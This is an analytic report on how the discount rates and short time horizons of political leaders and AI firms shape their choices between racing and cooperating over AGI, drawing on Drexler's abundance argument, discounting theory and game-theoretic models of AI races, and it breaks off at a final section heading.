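# Short time horizons of political leaders and AI firms, and how they discount distant AI payoffs

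## The promise of AI abundance and why its date matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of mental work that people do. Many people building AI expect such systems to make the world far richer, first by speeding up science and office work and later by running factories. If they are right, the governments and companies now competing over AI have a reason to cooperate, since there would be plenty for everyone and fighting over the lead could put that wealth at risk.

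The *abundance payoff*, a very large gain in wealth, health and capability from AI, lies mostly in the future. A *near-term position*, meaning a lead over rivals in model capability, market share, funding or military standing, is available now. How much weight decision-makers give to each depends partly on their *time horizon*, or how far ahead they look when judging the results of a choice. A president with two years left in office, or a company with eighteen months of cash, may not look far ahead.

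Economists call such decisions intertemporal choices. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, define them as decisions that trade off costs and benefits falling at different times, and credit Adam Smith with first seeing that they may determine the prosperity of nations. The AI case stands out for the size of the later payoff. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that this size is a reason to cooperate.

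### Drexler's argument

Drexler presented the argument in London in 2018 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. He set it out again in August 2024 in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an article in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. "Paretotopian" is his word for futures that nearly everyone alive today would strongly prefer to the present.

He starts with two parties, A and B, dividing a fixed quantity of resources, so whatever A gains, B loses. He then supposes that people value resources roughly by their logarithm, so doubling from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as doubling from $100 million to $200 million. This changes little while the total is fixed, because A and B still want opposite things.

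If the pie grows by 50 percent, both sides can gain, but a party that takes 90 percent of the new total leaves the other much worse off than before, and the temptation to grab stays strong. If the pie grows a thousandfold, even a party left with 10 percent ends up far better off than before. Drexler makes these points with diagrams, but his assumptions can also be put into numbers. If each party starts with half of today's pie, its gain is the natural logarithm (ln) of the ratio of its new holdings to its old ones.

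| Size of the pie | Equal split | Taking 90% | Left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 50% larger | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 times larger | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

Taking nearly everything more than doubles a party's gain when the pie is 50 percent larger, but adds less than a tenth when the pie is a thousand times larger. Drexler then considers conflict, because trying to take nearly everything invites resistance. If a failed attempt leaves a party with no more than it has today, the attempt is worth trying on the smaller pie with a better than 41 percent chance of success. On the thousandfold pie, the party would need a 92 percent chance. A real conflict could also leave it with much less than it has today.

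Drexler acknowledges in a footnote that, under plain logarithmic utility, taking 90 percent instead of 50 percent adds 0.59 to utility in every row of the table. The gain from taking the larger share therefore stays the same as total wealth grows, and becomes small only relative to the gain that sharing already brings. Drexler answers that people judge outcomes relative to their current position, and that most would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. That is plausible for personal consumption but less so for military power, where what counts is holding more than the other side. Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

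The argument also rests on two conditions that Drexler sets, one of which is that the expansion must fall within a "decision-making time horizon". He observes that the world economy has typically grown by around 3.5 percent a year. At that pace a thousandfold expansion takes about two centuries, which is further ahead than any government plans. In the 2018 talk, he said the AI case differs from ordinary competition over resources because the people deciding would be looking far enough ahead to take in the whole change.

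His other condition, given in a footnote, is that decision-makers face "what is in effect a single-step decision" about the whole expansion. If the same thousandfold growth came as ten doublings, with a fresh decision at each, the incentives would be quite different. Sharing one doubling equally is worth 0.69 and taking 90 percent of it is worth 1.28, so trying to take 90 percent is the better choice for anyone with more than a 54 percent chance of success. Politics and business mostly proceed in small steps, such as a budget or a product release, so a leader could believe in the thousandfold future and still never face a decision about all of it.

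### How discounting works

The standard way to model a time horizon is to shrink each payoff according to its delay. The *discount rate*, r, is the yearly rate at which a future payoff loses weight in a present decision. In the exponential model a payoff that arrives after t years counts today for

present value = payoff × δ^t, where δ = 1/(1 + r).

The *discount factor* δ is the weight given to a payoff one year away. In continuous time, a payoff t years away is worth payoff × e^(−rt) today, where r is the annual discount rate. The calculations below use this version. Small differences in the rate have large effects over long periods. At 3 percent, $100 due in 25 years counts for about $47 today. At 10 percent it counts for about $8, and at 25 percent for about 20 cents.

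An exponential discounter applies a constant discount rate, so one who prefers a larger, later payoff to a smaller, earlier one will still prefer it when the earlier date arrives. People often behave differently. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, point out that political scientists had mostly borrowed the exponential model without asking how well it fits, and they list its failures. People's discount rates fall as the delay grows, and they reverse their preferences. They discount small payoffs more steeply than large ones and gains more steeply than losses, and they prefer a sequence of payoffs that rises over time.

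Discounting at a falling rate is called hyperbolic discounting, and the extra pull of immediate payoffs is called present bias. A simple version, the quasi-hyperbolic model, gives an immediate payoff its full weight and multiplies every later one by a factor β, smaller than 1, on top of ordinary discounting. With β = 0.7 and an annual discount rate of 3 percent, a person offered $100 today or $120 in a year takes the $100, because the $120 counts for only about $82. Offered $100 in ten years or $120 in eleven, the same person chooses to wait for the $120, but switches to the $100 when year ten arrives. A government that discounts this way could sincerely promise to share the gains from AI at some later date and then break the promise when the date came.

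Streich and Levy applied the quasi-hyperbolic model to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of that game, a player does better by cheating, whatever the other player does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had argued that players who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation. Streich and Levy showed that present bias makes this harder than Axelrod suggested, because the gain from cheating is immediate and the punishment comes later.

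Present bias is well known, but how common it is remains uncertain. *Interpreting Time Horizon Effects in Inter-Temporal Choice* (2012) compares several ways of testing for it, using real money and two representative datasets. The most common test design reproduced the usual falling discount rate, while others produced constant or even rising rates. No standard model fitted all the answers. Representative samples also include few heads of government, so the results may not apply to them.

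### Four reasons to give a distant payoff little weight

Leaders and companies can discount the future steeply for different reasons. One is impatience. Someone who is sure they will receive a payoff and live to enjoy it may still want it sooner.

Another reason to discount a distant payoff is that a minister or manager may expect to lose the job before it arrives, leaving a successor to enjoy it. The yearly chance of leaving adds in full to the discount rate of someone who cares nothing about what happens afterward, but adds less if that person cares about a party, a country or grandchildren.

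Leaders may also doubt that the payoff will come at all. This obstacle worried Drexler most in 2018. He complained that the technologies policy-makers found credible did not overlap with the ones he thought realistic, so nobody in government could seriously discuss a world of abundance, let alone plan for one. He expected a "hard shove" from reality to change that eventually. Impatience lowers the value of a payoff more the later it is due, but a leader who gives abundance a 20 percent chance cuts its value by four fifths whether it is due in five years or fifty.

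Finally, a decision-maker may expect, with some reason, that abundance will arrive but go to somebody else. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists what would follow if AI systems surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expected the richest tenth of American households to hold 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, worries that citizens would also lose political influence. Governments have always needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them some influence that full automation would remove. The companies are aware of the problem. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported that when the company launched an institute in September 2026 to debate life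 after AGI, one of the institute's questions was how to give everyone a stake in AI-driven growth.

On Drexler's assumptions, though, a smaller share does little harm. If the pie were a thousand times larger, a party that got 0.09 percent of it would have as much as if it took 90 percent of today's. The more important doubt is whether a party would be shut out altogether or left at the mercy of whoever holds the rest.

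All four reasons can produce the same preference for position now, but they call for different remedies. A longer term in office will not persuade a leader who thinks AGI is hype, though new evidence about what AI can do might. The same evidence might not change an impatient leader's mind. A treaty that guarantees everyone a share of the benefits will not sway a leader who expects to be voted out before they arrive.

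### A break-even date

How far off can abundance be before a grab today looks better? The following illustration is this report's own. It takes Drexler's two parties, starting from an equal split, and gives one of them a choice. It can take 90 percent of today's pie now, which is worth ln 1.8 = 0.59, or it can wait and share a thousandfold expansion equally, which is worth ln 1000 = 6.91. Taking now forfeits the later gain. The two options are equal when

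0.59 = 6.91 × e^(−rT), which gives T = 2.46/r.

At a discount rate of 3 percent, waiting is better if the expansion is less than about 82 years away. At 10 percent the limit is 25 years, and at 25 percent it is 10. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| Break-even delay in years | r = 3% | r = 10% | r = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold gain, certain | 82 | 25 | 10 |
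| Thousandfold gain, 50% likely | 59 | 18 | 7 |
| Thousandfold gain, present bias of β = 0.7 | 70 | 21 | 8 |
| Tenfold gain, certain | 46 | 14 | 5 |
| Thousandfold gain, valued in proportion to resources | 238 | 71 | 29 |

The discount rate matters more here than the odds of abundance. Halving the odds shortens the time a patient actor would wait by 23 years, while raising the discount rate from 3 percent to 10 percent shortens it by 57. The last row complicates Drexler's argument. Logarithmic utility makes 90 percent of a vast total look hardly better than 50 percent, but it also shrinks the value of that total to only about twelve times that of a grab today. Someone who valued resources in simple proportion to their quantity would be greedier over the division and would wait almost three times as long for the total to grow.

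The calculation leaves out a lot. It assumes that the grab is certain to succeed and would cause no conflict, which makes grabbing look more attractive than it is. It also counts each gain once, on a single date, but this does not affect the comparison if both gains would last forever, because both are then multiplied by the same factor. If growth arrived gradually, some of the benefit would come before the final date and waiting would be easier.

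The most doubtful assumption is that seizing gains now means giving up the later ones. Many people in the AI race believe instead that today's leader will own most of what comes later. Binder calculates that in an economy whose output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If a party can seize gains now and still keep the later expansion, the date of abundance no longer affects its choice, and the only reason for restraint is the risk of failure or conflict.

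The calculation also leaves out a rival. A party that waits while the other grabs falls to 10 percent of today's pie, a loss of 1.61, nearly three times the gain from grabbing. Even a perfectly patient government might race to avoid that loss.

### When AGI might arrive

All this assumes that the payoff is distant, which several of the people closest to the technology now dispute. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, or roughly 2028 or 2029, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. Earlier in the year, he had expected it within three to five years.

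Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, personally believes the company has already reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether its new model qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). So part of the disagreement about the date is about what "AGI" means.

Outside forecasts of more advanced systems vary more widely. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave better than even odds that AI would outdo every human expert before 2029, and he expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the odds of AI outdoing every human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent. In Patel's *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* (2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently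 joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year without a slowdown.

Company leaders have an interest in making exciting forecasts, but their recent record is respectable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), AI researchers and Todd himself all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18. Hassabis's range would still end within the decade if it were stretched in the same proportion.

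### From AGI to broad wealth

A machine that can do all human mental work does not by itself build houses, but Hassabis expects a great deal to follow quickly. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report on his changing forecasts, quotes him predicting a century's worth of change within a decade. He believes people will feel the benefits first in their health.

Binder used the American government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work, including building more of themselves. Even with no new technology, output would double about every year if nearly all of it were reinvested, or every 20 months if people consumed half. Because the robots and automated factories do not exist yet, the first doubling of overall production would take several years. Electricity supply would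 take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Bringing the whole world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output, which Binder thinks possible within a decade or so of full automation.

*The industrial explosion*, an essay on the same subject, describes a faster start, with AI directing human workers and raising physical output tenfold within a few years. Present-day manufacturing gives less reason to expect such speed. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production now doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of one component, the high-precision reducer, limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output.

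Most economists expect nothing like an industrial explosion. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave the scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 3.5 percent a year. The AI experts' figure was 5.3 percent, as Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* notes. The economists cited the decades it took for electricity and computers to raise productivity, shortages of energy and chips, and an aging population. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) makes a related argument from computer science that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

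According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, annual growth of 3.5 percent would make the American economy of 2050 about 25 percent larger than the economists otherwise expect. That is half the expansion that Drexler gives as an example of growth too small to stop people from grabbing. At 3.5 percent, a thousandfold expansion would take two hundred years, more than twice the 82-year limit for the most patient actor in the table.

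The answer is different under Binder's figures. If total output followed his schedule for electricity and then doubled yearly, the tenth doubling would come about 14 years after AGI. If AGI is two to three years away, as Hassabis estimates, waiting beats grabbing for anyone with a discount rate below about 15 percent. If the 14 years instead start in 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation, the threshold falls to about 9 percent.

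The economists may well have been too cautious about the technology, since their survey closed before most of the progress of 2026. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will exist, so faster progress in the laboratories bears on only the smaller part of the disagreement. Measurement also explains some of the gap, because Binder counts physical goods and declines to convert them into GDP, arguing that their prices would collapse. The economists were themselves unsure, with an 80 percent range for growth in 2050 that ran from 1 to 7 percent, but even the top of that range is far below doubling every year.

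The early years would be hard on an impatient leader even if Binder is right. He expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers once AGI arrives, and the prices of physical goods to rise before they fall. Whoever held office then would have to deal with the shortages, and could easily be out of office before goods became abundant.

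## When impatience leads rivals to race in formal models

Waiting for abundance may be worthwhile only if the rival waits too. Economists and political scientists study such problems with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In many of their models, impatience makes cooperation harder. Patience can also do harm, by dragging out negotiations or by giving a state that expects to be overtaken a reason to attack first.

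### The threat of ending cooperation

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest starting point. The payoffs below come from *Game Theory*, a set of university lecture notes (Slantchev, 2004). Cooperating might mean keeping to an agreed limit on AI development, and cheating might mean secretly exceeding it. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
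| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A cheats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, both sides cheat and get 1 each, though both would have gotten 2 by cooperating. If the game goes on indefinitely, each side can cooperate until someone cheats and then cheat forever, a strategy called grim trigger. The *shadow of the future*, the influence of expected later dealings on how rivals behave now, may then keep both sides cooperating.

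How long a shadow do they need? With a discount factor of δ per round, permanent cooperation is worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A side that cheats gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the temptation to cheat, R the reward for cooperating and P the payoff once cooperation has ended. Raising T from 3 to 11 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

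The threshold of one half is harder to meet when rounds are longer, and a round lasts as long as the other side takes to notice cheating and respond. Impatience therefore does the most damage where cheating is easy to hide. If noticing and responding take one year, cooperation survives any discount rate up to 100 percent a year. The limit falls to 19 percent if they take four years and to 7 percent if they take ten.

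Drexler's figures for sharing or grabbing a larger pie fit the same formula. If each round offers the larger pie, and both sides return to what they have today once cooperation ends, the threshold for cooperation is 0.59 when the pie is 50 percent larger. It falls to 0.08 when the pie is a thousand times larger, so even a very impatient party would cooperate. But this requires the larger pie to be available already. Until abundance arrives, the punishment for cheating is the loss of something distant, which an impatient party gives little weight.

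Grim trigger is also the harshest punishment available. Slantchev shows that if the two sides forgive each other after one round of punishment, the threat never deters cheating with these payoffs, and two rounds deter it only if δ is at least 0.62. Cooperation unravels completely if both sides know which round is the last. Both will cheat in that round, since no punishment can follow, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. The endless version of the game is meant for players who do not know when it will end. A decisive lead in AI could work like a known final round for the side that expects to win it, because a loser with no power left could not punish the winner.

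### Why patience makes bargaining harder

In the Prisoner's Dilemma there is only one way to cooperate, but the parties to a real agreement must first settle its terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models two states that first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, and then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which either can break the deal.

The second stage works much as before. A state stays honest if

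r × L ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)],

where r is its discount rate, L the time before the other side detects cheating, a the yearly gain from cheating unnoticed, c the yearly cost of having no cooperation, and z the state's yearly benefit from the deal. Since r and L appear only as a product, halving the detection time lets a deal survive twice as much impatience. With a = 2, c = 1 and an even deal (z = 0.5), a five-year detection lag allows discount rates up to 14 percent a year. If one state gets only 0.2, its limit drops to 10 percent, so lopsided deals need more patience from the side that does badly out of them.

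The first stage reverses the effect of patience. Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each state holds out for its preferred deal until one gives in. A patient state has more to gain from holding out, because it values every future year under the better terms. It also loses less by waiting, since agreement next year is nearly as good to it as agreement now. If the better deal is worth x a year to the first state and the worse one y, and the second state gets what is left of 1, the average delay is

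(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of going without a deal. As r approaches zero, the delay grows without limit.

In Fearon's own example, x is 1, y is 0 and each state loses 5 a year without a deal. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the two sides agree within a year about 63 percent of the time. The other rows of the table use his formula with different discount rates.

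| Discount rate | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.3 years | 26% |
| 10% | 1 year | 63% |
| 25% | 5 months | 92% |

These are worst cases, because the states settle sooner in the game's other equilibria (outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy). The result also depends on the states having only two deals to choose from. Fearon acknowledges that if they could divide the benefits in any proportion and knew each other's bottom line, they would agree at once in standard models, however patient they were. Long delays can return when each side is unsure how little the other would accept, because holding out is then a way to look tough.

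He found some support in diplomatic history. A study of the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, for instance, found little evidence that fear of cheating had hampered the talks, and much other research described governments struggling to agree on terms. But he warned that this record is biased. Governments seldom negotiate seriously over a deal they do not expect to be able to enforce, so where impatience or poor monitoring ruled out cooperation, there may be no negotiations to study.

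An agreement on how to share the wealth from AI would be an extreme case for this model. Its terms might matter for generations, and Fearon shows that states bargain harder the longer they expect a deal to last. The standoff is shorter when the two sides lose a lot from delay compared with the difference between the deals. On Drexler's argument, AI makes this loss enormous compared with what they are quarreling over. If the expansion is decades away, though, they may lose little by waiting another year.

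### When patience is a reason to fight

Patience can also lead to war when one side is growing stronger. The two sides then face a *commitment problem*, in which both want a deal that one of them will later have reason to break. The rising state would like to promise its rival generous terms permanently, but the rival knows that the rising state can demand better terms for itself once it is stronger.

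Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sets out the conditions. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. If they fight today, the rising state wins everything with probability p. From the next period on, its chance will be p + s, where s is the shift in power. War permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefit. By attacking now, the declining state can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) in each period. If it waits, the best it can do is to take the whole benefit once and then pay the risen state what that state could win by fighting. Attacking is better when

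(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − δ(p + s)(1 − d).

This condition is easier to meet when δ is larger. Suppose that the rising state's chance of victory will go from 30 to 70 percent in a year and that war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. The declining state then attacks if its discount factor δ is above 0.79, which corresponds to a discount rate below 27 percent. It would go to war at a discount rate of 10 percent, but at 40 percent it would take this year's advantage and accept the decline.

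*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to superintelligence, arguing that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it. A government would attack for this reason only if it believed a shift in power was coming, so doubt about AI weakens the case for attacking as well as the case for sharing abundance.

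Patience makes preventive war attractive only if most of the future would survive the fighting. Powell's condition can hold only if s is greater than d/(1 − d), so a war that destroyed half of everything would never be worth starting, however patient the attacker and however large the shift. If war would also destroy the prospect of abundance, a patient government has much more to lose.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

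Unlike the models above, the one in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) was built for AI companies, which can endanger themselves as well as each other by moving too fast. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to pace frontier AI. They use *racing* to mean developing at full speed and *pacing* to mean developing only as fast as safety work can keep up.

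Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race) and can change it at any moment. Each firm's capability grows at its chosen speed, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. A disaster can happen at any time while the frontier is above this threshold, but not while it is at or below it. In most versions of the model, disaster becomes more likely the further the frontier is above the threshold. If the firms pause after the frontier has passed the threshold, existing systems remain dangerous until the threshold catches up with them.

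A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). A firm's progress raises its profit by more than equal progress by its rival lowers it, so both gain if they advance together. Development costs nothing. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms ignore any other harm it does.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms move along the threshold together and pause if they are slightly above it. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when to stop and wait for it.

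Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the *effective hazard*. This is the constant level of risk at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as it is under the actual, changing risk. Their main theorem divides the possibilities at two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | Racing strategy | Pacing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Lasting pacing impossible |
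| Between the cutoffs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing both firms racing with both pacing. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and this extra growth is worth the danger if it exceeds the effective hazard. Either firm can secure at least the value of a joint race by racing on its own, so neither would stick to pacing.

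The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. By slowing down, this firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α and gets no relief in return, so slowing down is worthwhile only at a higher level of risk. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on their expectations.

### What a higher discount rate does

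When a race begins at the safety threshold and risk grows with the overshoot, the race is fairly safe at first and more dangerous later. The effective hazard is the average risk over the race, weighted at each moment by the discounted profit the firm still expects to survive to earn. An impatient firm gives most of the weight to the early, safer part, so its effective hazard is lower than a patient firm's, even though both face the same dangers.

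If the risk jumps to a fixed level as soon as the frontier passes the threshold, every part of the race is equally dangerous. The average risk is then the same however the parts are weighted, so the discount rate affects neither the effective hazard nor the cutoffs. How much impatience matters therefore depends on whether the technology becomes dangerous immediately or gradually once it runs ahead of safety.

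Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a risk equal to about 6.41 times the overshoot. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. With tied firms, the value of racing from the threshold, per unit of current profit, is

R = ∫ exp[−(r − 1)t − 1.603t²] dt, taken from zero to infinity,

and the effective hazard is 1/R − (r − 1). The value of pacing is 1/(r − 0.5). They set r at 3, which gives an effective hazard of 0.90. Changing only r moves the firms into the other two regions.

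| Discount rate r | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.667 | 1.12 | Only the pacing strategy survives |
| 3 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.90 | Both survive |
| 7 | 0.155 | 0.154 | 0.47 | No lasting pacing |

At r = 3, a race reduces each firm's value by about 14 percent, but the firms may still race. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival is going to race anyway, racing is worth slightly more to the leader than slowing down (0.345 versus 0.340), so the leader races. At r = 7, racing is slightly better for both firms. Another of their theorems shows that at this rate a permanent race is the only equilibrium for firms that start level at the threshold, even if they can reward and punish each other for past behavior.

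The table's discount rates of 2, 3 and 7 are per unit of model time, not per year. One unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, which in this example multiplies its profit by about 7.4 if the rival stands still. If that took ten years, the three rates would be 20, 30 and 70 percent a year, and an effective hazard of 0.90 would mean a 9 percent yearly risk. The firms switch regions at about r = 2.5 and r = 6.5, which would then be 25 and 65 percent a year. If the same progress took only two years, and safety work and risk sped up in proportion, the switches would come at 125 and 325 percent a year. A given yearly discount rate therefore matters less when progress is rapid, because the danger arrives too soon for even an impatient firm to ignore.

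Even patient firms will race from some starting points. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period without growth while the danger remains, so the firms keep racing. Faster safety work helps, but the racing equilibrium can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm does. Patience can also increase risk. When the hazard is constant in the middle region, sufficiently patient firms can both earn more by taking turns running ahead of safety than by pacing, with each tolerating the other's turn for the sake of its own.

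### When progress is hidden

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see exactly what the other is doing. In practice, AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and the rival cannot see the capability during that lag. A firm that races secretly can build a lasting lead before the other responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough.

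Here the discount rate matters even when the risk is constant. With the same α, β and g and a fixed hazard of 0.75, halfway between the cutoffs, their formula gives a longest tolerable lag of 0.43 units of time at r = 2, 0.27 at r = 3 and 0.10 at r = 7. If a unit is ten years, that is about four years for the most patient firms and one year for the least patient. Fearon's model has much the same tradeoff between patience and monitoring.

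The paper concludes that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as the nonprofit METR work inside the company. This would be easier than changing how much investors or managers care about the future. It would not help in the lowest region, where firms prefer to race even when they can see each other's progress perfectly.

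### Near and distant prizes

In a different kind of model, the main variable is when the prize arrives. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, imagine teams that must complete W rounds of development to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. The first to finish gets a large prize B, and in each round the teams share a smaller benefit b. A team can follow safety rules, which lowers its payoff, or ignore them and go s times faster. An unsafe team may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. The other teams may also catch it in any round, in which case it earns nothing from that round.

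In the main example, the prize B is 10,000 and the income per round b is 4. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, which far outweighs everything else, so speed decides the outcome. This is the early regime. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and teams do better by focusing on their current income. In this late regime, safe behavior usually takes over, provided the chance of a setback or of being found out is high enough.

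The thresholds in the early regime follow from the prize alone. Two safe teams share the prize B over W rounds, while two unsafe teams share it s times faster but keep it only if they escape a setback. If the probability of a setback is q, everyone is better off safe when 1 > (1 − q)s, or q > 1 − 1/s. For safe behavior to spread, it also has to do well against unsafe teams, which take the whole prize when they meet safe ones. That raises the requirement to q > 1 − 1/(3s). For teams that gain 50 percent in speed by cutting corners, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the probability of a setback is between these two values, the teams would all be better off safe, but most of them end up unsafe.

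In the model by Han and colleagues, a nearer prize makes the race worse, because only the winner gets it and everyone has a reason to hurry as the prize approaches. By contrast, a nearer date made waiting easier for Drexler's two parties because they could share the payoff. A team that heavily discounted a distant, winner-takes-all prize would probably care less about the race and more about its income now. Short horizons could then slow the competition, as long as present income did not depend on being ahead.

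In the late regime, when the risk of a setback is low, teams are more careful than is good for society as a whole, and Han and colleagues suggest that policy should encourage them to take more risks. That advice depends on knowing how far away the prize is, which experts still dispute. With more teams in the race, individual and collective interests conflict across a wider range of risk levels. However, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less unsafe behavior when a few well-connected competitors influence many others, which arguably resembles the AI industry more than a race among equals does.

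### When self-interest favors a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two rival states would voluntarily stop developing superintelligence. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which would be ruinous for both sides. A safe win is worth 1. The most important variable is C, the harm from losing control, measured in the same units.

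For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds for C, at about 1.6 and 8.9. Whatever its rival does, each state races if C is below the lower threshold and pauses if C is above the upper one. In between, each prefers to do what its rival does, so the outcome depends on trust. Making the contest less than winner-takes-all, by reducing the advantage from 1 to 0.7, lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is clearly ahead, it may also pause while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

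This pattern closely resembles the one Fudenberg and Koh found for firms, although the two models have little in common mathematically. Both have a wide middle range in which rivals may race even though they would prefer to hold back together.

The moratorium model does not include time, so showing the effect of impatience requires a rough extension. Suppose that the harm from losing control is 10 times as large as the benefit of a safe win, but comes ten years after the victory. A state that did not discount the future would pause regardless of trust. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the discounted harm is 7.4 times the benefit, and at 10 percent it is 3.7 times. At either rate, whether the state pauses depends on trust. At 25 percent, the discounted harm is only 0.8 times the benefit, and the state races. Impatience can therefore stop a moratorium from serving a state's interests.

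Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but setting up an institute costs a government very little, and none of this evidence shows that any government puts the cost of losing control at nine times the value of winning.

### Who the player is

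Most of these results depend on a discount rate, and the models differ over whose rate it is. In Fearon's model the player is a state, but he admits that states are not single actors. A leader may be slow to make a new offer because winning over ministries and interest groups at home takes so much work. Powell describes a related problem in which factions inside a country cannot trust each other to share what they have, so the country goes to war when a unified state would have stayed at peace.

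The players in Fudenberg and Koh's model are profit-maximizing firms, though the authors think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A single discount rate covers everyone in a firm, so the model doesn't distinguish a founder who wants to build AGI from an investor who wants to sell the shares next year. The players in Han and colleagues' model are 100 simulated competitors that copy whichever strategy has been doing best, without weighing the future against the present.

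Roussel and colleagues treat each country as one rational actor, which they list among the model's limitations. They give the example of the American presidency, where the party in power must also compete every four years to keep it, and what best helps it do so may be bad for the country. If the models included a leader who expects to leave office soon and cares little about what follows, that leader would be more willing than the country to race at the expense of safety when the danger builds up slowly, but less willing to start a preventive war whose benefits would go to a successor.

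## Why leaders and managers can be more impatient than those they serve

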